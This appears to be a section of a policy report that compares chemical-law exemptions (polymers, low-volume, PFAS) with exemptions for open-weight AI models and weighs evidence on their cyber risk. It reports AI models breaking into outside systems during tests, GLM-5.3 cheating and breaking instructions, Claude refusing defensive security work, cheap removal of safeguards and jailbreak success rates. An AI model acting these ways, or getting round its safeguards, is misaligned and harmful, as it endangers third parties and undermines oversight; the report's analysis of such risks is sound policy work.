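Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and many coatings, have had their own exemption since 1984, on the reasoning that very large molecules don't easily enter living cells. To qualify, a polymer generally needs an average molecular weight of at least 1,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), and its share of smaller molecules is limited. Polymers that break down are ineligible, according to EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Under *Polymers*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, manufacturers decide for themselves whether their products qualify.

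The low-volume exemption is based on the assumption that making less of a chemical exposes fewer people to it. The limit was 1,000 kilograms a year until 1995 and has been 10,000 since. eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* sets out a 30-day review, which is shorter than the standard one, and production can't start until the EPA approves. The manufacturer must keep to the sites, uses and safety controls in its application, and it has 15 working days to report any new evidence that the chemical may not qualify. If a second company applies to make the same chemical, the EPA considers the combined volume. The polymer exemption, by contrast, requires no review.

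The EPA may grant either exemption only if it finds that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment.

### Exemptions in EU law

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, bases its requirements mainly on how much of a substance each company makes or imports.

| Tonnes a year per company | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | no registration |
| 1 to 10 | registration with basic data |
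| 10 to 100 | more tests and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | further studies, often of long-term effects |
| 1,000 or more | the fullest set of studies |

A company that makes 9 tonnes of a new chemical a year would have to register it in the EU with basic data, but could apply for the low-volume exemption in the United States.

REACH requires less information on intermediates (substances that a factory uses up in making something else) if the company strictly contains them. It doesn't require registration of polymers, but a polymer's manufacturer must make sure that someone has registered the smaller molecules used to build the polymer if they make up at least 2% of its weight and total at least a tonne a year. EU legislators doubted that this would always be enough and told the European Commission to review whether some polymers should need registration.

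### What the filing counts show

The table gives yearly averages calculated from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It leaves out the 2016 fiscal year, when the law changed. The low-volume figures include requests to modify earlier exemptions.

| Fiscal years | Full notices a year | Low-volume applications a year | Low-volume share |
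|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 617 | 430 | 41% |
| 2017–2018 | 394 | 360 | 48% |
| 2019–2024 | 179 | 247 | 58% |

The exemption's share in the last column rose because full notices fell faster than low-volume applications. Between the first and last periods, full notices fell by 71% and low-volume applications by 43%, so the rising share does not necessarily mean that companies moved from full review to the exemption.

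The sharpest change came in fiscal year 2019, when full notices dropped from 371 to 178. Low-volume exemption applications also fell, by 45, whereas they would have risen by 193 if companies had replaced every lost notice with an application. Some companies may still have switched to the exemption while others gave up on new chemicals, and the totals don't show how many did each. Others may have used the polymer exemption, but manufacturers haven't had to report exempt polymers individually since May 1995, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*.

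The American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) links the drop to a fee increase in October 2018, from $2,500 to $16,000 for a full notice. The council represents manufacturers, who want lower fees, but the timing fits, since the fiscal year starts in October. The 2016 amendments had also made full review more demanding by requiring the EPA to make a formal finding on risk for every notice. The agency had previously let about 80% of new chemicals go to market without one.

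Delays are another reason to prefer the exemption. Of 453 new chemicals under review in 2026, 307 had been waiting more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the EPA also misses its 30-day deadline for low-volume applications. Even so, a company may save far more time than the 60-day difference between the two deadlines.

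Richard Engler, a chemist at the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, told Bloomberg Law in *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* that a company can start selling a chemical under the low-volume exemption while it files a full notice for larger volumes. A low-volume application therefore isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid full review. By February 2024, more than 460 of the exemptions the EPA had granted were for chemicals that had since joined the inventory. But companies had filed more than 13,000 low-volume applications by 2016, so most exempt chemicals probably never went through full review.

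### Volumes and innovation

These counts don't show whether companies limit production to stay below a threshold. Economists could look for bunching, as they did with American companies just below $75 million, but they would need exact production volumes. The EPA assumes that every low-volume applicant will make the full 10,000 kilograms unless it commits to less, and the EU's chemicals agency publishes only tonnage bands. A large number of registrations in the lowest band would be weak evidence, because companies would make many chemicals in small amounts even without a threshold. REACH may make companies hold back production, as some claim, but the public data can't confirm it.

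The effect on innovation is also hard to measure. Before REACH, EU law required tests on new substances starting at 10 kilograms a year, while the 100,000 or so substances already on the market by 1981 mostly went without comparable tests. In a 2001 White Paper, the European Commission counted only about 2,700 new substances since 1981 and argued that the system had held back innovation. The argument is plausible because a company could avoid the tests by finding a new use for an old chemical. But the Commission was comparing two decades of new products with everything industry had accumulated before, and its count doesn't show how many new substances companies would have introduced under equal rules. REACH removed most of the difference by requiring companies to register old substances too, by 2018 at the latest.

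### How the PFAS exemptions failed

PFAS are a large family of chemicals built around carbon and fluorine. They repel water and oil, which makes them useful in coatings, and they break down extremely slowly. Researchers have linked several of them to cancer and weaker immune systems.

In 1995 the EPA extended the polymer exemption to polymers containing fluorine, because the best information at the time suggested that they were stable. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notification Exemption for Polymers* (2010), the manufacturer 3M reported to the agency in 1999 that PFOS, one of the PFAS, was widespread in people and wildlife. The next year 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. The EPA then found evidence that the exempted polymers might break down and release their fluorinated parts, which hardly degrade any further. A polymer's large size therefore no longer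 indicated low risk if the polymer could release these smaller, persistent molecules.

The EPA proposed to exclude these polymers in March 2006 and did so in January 2010, but it let existing manufacturers continue under the exemption until 27 January 2012, more than 12 years after 3M's first reports. In the 2010 rule, the EPA also told manufacturers that they could apply for the low-volume exemption instead.

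Many PFAS did enter the market that way. The EPA told the Environmental Working Group (EWG), which campaigns on chemicals, that 490 PFAS had received exemptions since 2000, in addition to about 80 exemptions for long-chain PFAS, most of which were granted before 2000. These totals don't show how many manufacturers moved from one exemption to the other after 2010. Earthjustice's *EPA's Newly Announced Plan to Rein in PFAS is Lacking* asserts that more PFAS reach the market through exemptions than through full review, but the exemption totals can't confirm this without the number of PFAS that passed full review.

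Volume was a poor measure of risk for chemicals that last so long. A company that released 10 tonnes a year of a substance that never broke down would have added 200 tonnes to the environment after 20 years without exceeding the annual limit. Six hundred such exemptions would allow production of up to 6,000 tonnes a year, though actual production may have been much lower.

In April 2021 the EPA announced that it generally expected to refuse new low-volume exemptions for PFAS. It reviewed eight applications after that and found all of them ineligible. The EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made this policy a rule, which took effect on 17 January 2025 and was still in force in July 2026. The agency now rejects any application for a low-volume PFAS exemption without examining it, so the manufacturer has to file a full notice.

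Some companies and trade groups objected that PFAS are too varied to treat as one category and that the EPA had no evidence of risk for all of them. The EPA agreed that they vary, but replied that it rarely had enough data to conclude within 30 days that one was safe. It added that the rule was not a finding that every PFAS is dangerous. This is a good answer given the legal test, because an exemption requires a positive finding and a manufacturer that can't get an exemption can still use the full procedure. The SBA Office of Advocacy, in *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA* (2024), had complained that the EPA hadn't properly assessed the effect on small businesses. The EPA estimated that the whole rule, including its other changes, would cost industry a net total of about $203,000 a year.

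The new rule left the old exemptions in place. In *Petition to the United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Madiraju, Gartner and Joglekar, 2022), environmental groups had asked the EPA to revoke about 600 of them. The petition notes that in 1985 and again in 1995 the EPA itself called revocation the most important safeguard in the scheme. The EPA said in 2024 that it would consider revoking exemptions only case by case.

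The EPA has relied mainly on asking companies to give up their low volume exemptions for PFAS. This worked fairly well in 2016, when companies withdrew more than half of the 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS that the agency had targeted, probably because many companies were already abandoning those chemicals. It worked much less well when the agency extended the request to all PFAS in 2021. After 11 months, companies had withdrawn less than 3% of the exemptions, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, which noted that they faced no penalty for refusing. EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program*, updated in September 2026, lists 58 withdrawals, fewer than a tenth of the total, the latest from March 2024. Companies that withdraw an exemption may still sell their existing stock.

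The EPA is considering new exemptions from a separate duty to report PFAS. Under its November 2025 proposal, companies would not have to report PFAS that they made for research or that made up 0.1% or less of a product, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

### Replacing bisphenol A with bisphenol S

A rule that names one substance can leave a hazard in place even without an exemption. Bisphenol A (BPA), which can disrupt hormones, was common in the heat-sensitive paper used for shop receipts. Since January 2020, the EU has banned such paper if it contains 0.02% or more BPA by weight. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a chemically similar substance that the ban didn't cover.

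A 2015 review of laboratory studies by Rochester and Bolden had already found BPS about as hormonally active as BPA. In January 2023 the EU added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern, partly because it can harm reproduction. The manufacturers had complied with the restriction, but people handling receipts may have gained little. The EU's 2024 rules on food packaging are broader, covering BPA and other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as having certain serious hazards.

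The US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar weakness, because it restricted two models by name but not rival models.

### What carries over to AI

The polymer exemption was reasonable given the evidence available in 1995. It failed because the category came to include products that didn't behave as the EPA had assumed. An exemption for open-weight models could fail the same way if regulators assume they are less capable than closed ones, since a more capable open model would still qualify. The EU's AI Act limits this problem by excluding models with systemic risk from its exemption, but the American review framework reportedly has no such exclusion.

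American chemicals law also gave the EPA a reason to act when the evidence changed, because the exemptions were lawful only while the agency could support its finding on risk. Low-volume manufacturers must send the agency unfavourable evidence about their own products. Legislators could attach a similar duty to an exemption for open models, requiring developers to tell the regulator if they discover a dangerous ability after publishing the weights. Nobody could recall the model, but the people responsible for defending against misuse would have some warning.

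Ending an exemption mostly affects future products. A grace period like the EPA's two-year one for polymers would therefore be riskier for open models, because every model published during it would remain available. A limit of 10,000 kilograms restricts the supply of a chemical because someone has to manufacture each kilogram, but a limit on downloads would do little to restrict the spread of an open model because anyone can copy the file.

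The popularity of the low-volume exemption is weak evidence of how many AI developers would publish weights to avoid a duty. An exempt chemical company gives up much less than a developer that publishes its weights, because it keeps its recipe and its customers and can apply for full review when demand grows.

PFAS also differ from model weights in how they cause harm. They can contaminate drinking water without anyone intending it and stay there for decades, whereas weights do nothing until someone runs them. Most users move on when a better model appears, though an older one may be enough for a criminal. Models are also much quicker to test. The EPA found 30 days too short for PFAS largely because data on toxicity and exposure were missing, and new studies can take months or years. Evaluators with access to a model can run thousands of tests in a few days, so they could learn far more about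 it in the 30 days that the American framework allows than regulators could learn about a new chemical in the same time.

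## Whether open and closed release differ in risk: tests and incident records

An exemption for open-weight models gives up more safety the riskier those models are compared with closed ones. The difference in risk varies from model to model, because it depends on a model's capabilities and on what people can still do about the model after its release.

### Five parts of the risk

| Part of the risk | Closed model | Open-weight model |
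|---|---|---|
| Capability | depends on the model | depends on the model, and others can add to it |
| Safeguards | refusals, filters on requests, monitoring, bans | mainly refusals, which users can remove |
| Withdrawal and repair | possible for all users at once | possible only where the holder of a copy cooperates |
| Visibility of misuse | the developer can check its logs | nobody sees what happens on a private machine |
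| Outside scrutiny | by people the developer lets in | by anyone |

How a model is released matters most for the three middle rows. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can often undo that training easily, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. That paper is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for their own purposes, and standard tests often failed to show the damage.

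The permanence of open release worries regulators, but AISI counts it as a benefit because no provider can change or retire a model that users already hold. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, which could not have happened to a company running downloaded weights.

Open release allows more scrutiny than closed release, though the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. But closed developers can give selected testers more access than ordinary customers get. When the British and American governments compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off.

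### How far open models trail

If open-weight models were years behind, their weaker safeguards would hardly matter. The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score on some test and look up when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model that the public could use, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

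That gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. For Kimi K3 in July, it was 95 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap using a version of the index that covers only cyber skills.

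| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, 31 points | Raschka |
| General ability, at release in July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days, 45 points | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | leading open models | 4 months, 8 points | Epoch AI |
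| Cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | AISI |

The indexes use different scales, so only the times can be compared between them, not the points. Those times still depend on the choice of test, and people judge the same release very differently. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks, including a ranking for website code. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the gap was six months and thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against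 measuring several years of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time.

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed since 2024, when one estimate put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, but it isn't clear that it is still shrinking. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. But *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. A month also represents more progress than it used to. When two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

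All these comparisons start from a model's release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that. Open models may therefore be further behind the best existing models than behind the best ones on sale.

### Testing open models for the worst case

OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests. It trained a version of gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and then measured how dangerous it was, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* This is a sensible design for an open release, because an attacker who has the weights can modify the model to carry out requests that the published version refuses.

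OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people already had. That conclusion is plausible, because gpt-oss clearly wasn't far ahead of what anyone could already download. The larger gpt-oss model scores 141 on Epoch AI's general index, while two Chinese open-weight models released shortly before it, DeepSeek's updated R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, score 142 and 146. The margins of error overlap, and a general index can't rule out that gpt-oss is better at a particular skill in biology.

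OpenAI chose the test, ran it and judged the result, which weakens the evidence. Özcan and colleagues also object that a comparison with existing models sets a standard that shifts as new models are released. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Earlier that year, Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

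Governments have since done some of this testing themselves, though usually after release. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from tasks suited to a technically minded beginner to tasks that need more than ten years' experience. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

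*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far AI models got in a simulated attack on a company network. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST.) GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in June 2026, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The best American closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected networks that someone has already broken into.

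The same assessment used ExploitBench, in which models try to write programs that take advantage of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

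Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and was much better at building exploits. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release because of the model's hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, with 100 tasks from other software projects, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Z.ai's previous model scored zero.

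Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for compulsory testing of open models, so it had reasons to stress this result. But others have found similar results. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to the roughly 200 million users of its Firefox browser. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

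### How well safeguards survive

Capability tests understate the practical difference between open and closed models. The governments tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, but the public uses them with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model than from a closed one that is six months ahead but refuses to help.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed every time against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude's safeguards can still be bypassed, as Fable 5's were in June, but Anthropic could repair that fault for all its users, while Z.ai can't repair copies of GLM-5.3 that it doesn't run.

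Other Chinese open-weight models did little better. Refusals barely slowed AISI's tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance is useful to a company that runs GLM-5.2 for its customers, but much less effective against someone who has the weights and can retrain them. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, and many users don't need to pay that because thousands of altered copies of open-weight models are already online.

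A developer could instead try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data or erase it from the model later. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that erasure and other tamper-resistant designs either damage useful abilities or fail when someone works around them. Filtering should last longer, because removing a refusal doesn't give the model knowledge it never had. It probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised biology papers without much harm to the rest of the model, but the skills needed to attack software are largely those needed to write and repair it.

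### Marginal risk when the gap is short

To estimate marginal risk, one has to decide which existing models to compare a release with.

Suppose dangerous capability is scored from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 70, and the best closed model scores 90. A developer then publishes the weights of a new model that also scores 90. The release adds nothing to what criminals can do if the closed model's safeguards are useless, but it adds 20 points if those safeguards work perfectly, because criminals could previously use only the model that scores 70. Actual safeguards fall between these extremes, so much of the argument over marginal risk is about how well closed models' safeguards work. Evidence from GLM-5.3 and Claude suggests that they work imperfectly but far better than those on open-weight models.

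By this calculation, releasing gpt-oss added little risk because stronger open-weight models already existed. Releasing GLM-5.3 added much more, because no one could previously download a model with that level of cyber ability.

A rule that relies on marginal risk also has a flaw that no single developer can correct. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the last, each can truthfully say that its release adds little, even though together they have added 20 points. Someone therefore has to track the total increase as well as each release, which is hard for developers that set their own standards.

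Open release can do harm even if a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, because it shortens the time defenders have to prepare. The harm is limited because, if the rival's model is three months away, a developer that holds its own back prevents at most three months of misuse. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a flaw is found, the repair still has to reach everyone's computer, and GLM-5.3 was released to the public less than five months after Mythos Preview.

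The gap may also depend on closed developers. thezvi describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled". If open developers distill closed models, a review that delayed the public release of closed models would also delay some of the open models that follow, even if it applied only to closed ones.

### What has happened in use

The best-known case of deliberate misuse involved a closed model. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work (*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*). They broke the operation into pieces, which presumably made each request look less suspicious.

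Closed models also got into real systems in 2026 without anyone intending it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed that their models, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, entered outside systems during tests.

These accidents don't show that closed release is riskier, because they happened during testing, and a developer that plans to publish its weights has to test the model too. Open-weight models also misbehave when given such tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some tests and succeeded at multi-stage attacks in others. If anything, the accidents are a reason to supervise testing whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

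The record for open-weight models is much smaller. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) credits this observation to Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models and thought it weakened the case for banning them. Later that month, people began to use the name "Black October" for a run of critical vulnerability disclosures. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) raises a serious question, but the disclosures don't answer it, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack and closed models can also find flaws. Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing software.

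Misuse of closed models is more likely to appear in these records, so the records are not evidence that criminals prefer them. A company that hosts a model keeps logs, can search them for abuse and sometimes publishes what it finds. Someone running downloaded weights leaves no such record with the developer, and the victim usually can't tell which model was used. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with each kind of model. If hosting companies report ten of the closed-model attacks and investigators identify a downloaded model in two of the others, closed models will appear five times as dangerous.

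Popularity also skews the incident record toward closed models. They had close to 80% of usage on OpenRouter in mid-2025, so they would account for most misuse even if every user were equally likely to do harm.

The bias is weaker for open-weight models that run on someone else's servers, which are a large part of the market. Fireworks AI, which hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A host of that size could look for abuse much as OpenAI does. But it can't stop a banned customer from running the same weights elsewhere, so the most careful criminals are the least likely to appear in its logs.

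### Two readings of the evidence

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight models are not inherently less secure, because anyone can examine them. The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and propose a fix, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that people understand poorly. Researchers can still learn more with the weights than without them, but when they find a dangerous ability, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

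The other argument in the Brookings piece is stronger. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models, it needed help at once. It first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2. Strict safeguards can therefore hinder security work as well as inconvenience users.

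The Hugging Face episode supports giving defenders a model that will help them, but that doesn't always require releasing it to everyone. Selected defenders were given Mythos Preview, which found thousands of flaws. However, selective access leaves out organisations that nobody thought to include, and a small company under attack can't wait for approval. Still, GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face, so the episode doesn't show that defenders need open release of the most capable models.

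Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further, arguing that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims. Firefox can update itself on millions of computers soon after Mozilla releases a fix, but old hospital equipment may never get one. Ament and colleagues found that even for Firefox, the attacks were ready before the updates.

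On the opposing reading, an irreversible decision needs stricter checks than a reversible one. Özcan and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't wait for a disaster to prove the danger, because by then the model will have spread widely. Their argument holds even if open-weight models are no more dangerous on average. Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its new model has a serious hidden danger. If it offers hosted access first and the danger appears after two months, the harm lasts two months. If it publishes the weights instead, the harm continues until defences improve or nobody finds the model useful any more. The same few weeks of testing before release would prevent far more harm in the second case.

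The argument is weaker for less capable models. Strict checks on a model that adds nothing to what people can already download would take time and money without preventing harm. Irreversibility also matters less where defences can improve quickly, as in well-maintained software, than in biology. The argument supports stricter checks on open release only above some level of capability, which is also where proposals for tiered release would apply them.

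The Brookings piece, published on 10 August, found little or no evidence for the security threats attributed to Chinese open-weight models. That was a fair description of the public record at the time. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three weeks later, and tests since then have produced evidence of dangerous capability, although no disaster has been documented.

### Release modality as a stand-in for risk

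Under an exemption for open-weight models, officials check whether a model's weights are public instead of measuring how dangerous it is. This shortcut is useful in one respect, because the most capable models are closed. An official who could test only a few models a year, and wanted to test the strongest, would do well to start with the closed ones.

Below the most capable models, release type is a poor guide to capability. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 152, while the hosted models GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 score 146 and 143. A rule that covered only closed models would apply to the two weaker models and exempt Kimi K2.6, which also has less protection against misuse. The American review framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, so it leaves out the two weaker closed models, but it still exempts the stronger open one.

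GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a model that such a rule wrongly exempts. It builds exploits about as well as a model that Anthropic wouldn't release to the public, and its safeguards hardly work. The US government could not have made Z.ai submit the model to a voluntary review anyway, so this shows a flaw in the principle behind the exemption more than in the American framework.

Amazon's Ergo is a better test of that framework. Amazon published the weights on 1 December 2026, and Raschka rates the model on par with Claude Fable 5 in general ability. Fable 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department restricted in June, yet six months later an American company could publish the weights of a comparable model without a review. Ergo may be weaker than Fable 5 at hacking, since the index measures general ability, and a test before release would have shown whether it was. Officials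 might also have decided that a model six months behind was no longer state of the art.

The models that the shortcut wrongly covers weaken the case for it less, because the result is paperwork or delay. Similarly, the EU exemption gives up little safety because it waives documentation requirements but not testing.

China's draft controls are stricter on publishing weights than on hosted access, which fits the evidence on safeguards and withdrawal better than the American exclusion does. But because the licence would be automatic, the controls would do little to restrict publication, and the espionage campaign that used Claude shows that people can do harm with hosted access alone.

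Open release mostly increases risk, contrary to the assumption behind exempting open-weight models. Between two equally capable models, the one with public weights is harder to safeguard, repair and monitor. Open-weight models have been safer overall mainly because they were less capable, and by December 2026 they trailed closed models by about three months in general ability and perhaps six months in hacking.

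## Rules scoped by compute, spending or capability instead of release

Legislators who don't want to use release as a proxy for risk need another way to decide whom a law covers. American states have used training compute and revenue, and one of the main bills in Congress adds spending on AI. None of these measures is known to exempt open-weight models, but some duties are much harder to meet once a model's weights are published, and every test leaves developers some room to avoid the rules.

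### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three as enacted. The laws differ mostly in detail, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

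| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Scope | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | in force | more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | transparency and incident reports; published risk framework for large developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | enacted | largely the same | largely the same |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | in committee; sponsor has since revised it | more than 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and spending | the same reports; audits in the higher tiers |
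| MONITOR Act | introduced in the Senate | advanced models | federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | frontier models | risk frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report on release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months counts as large, and must also publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation must continuously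 assess whether the developer's safety measures are good enough.

Publishing weights does not take a developer out of any tier. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and California's law uses nearly the same words. The FRONTIER Act also lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. A developer that hosted a covered model for two months and then published the weights would have to report twice, while one that published them on the first day would report once. This slightly favours publishing immediately, which is less cautious. The developer would not need anyone's permission in either case.

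*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House are behind the SAFE AI Act. The announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but gave no thresholds and did not mention open weights. According to Hashim and colleagues, neither of these bills nor the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws.

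### Duties that depend on control of the model

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, however the developer released them. The bill required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Early wording extended this duty to copies and derivative models, and open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

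The amendment made the duty possible to perform, but a shutdown would now leave downloaded copies running. The final bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified versions, unless someone else's fine-tuning was very extensive and cost more than $10 million. This duty was also heavier for a developer that published weights, because a developer that hosts its model can decide who fine-tunes it and watch what they do with it.

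Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency law, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and mostly requires developers to write and publish documents, which they can do equally well with or without control of the weights. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks of this kind.

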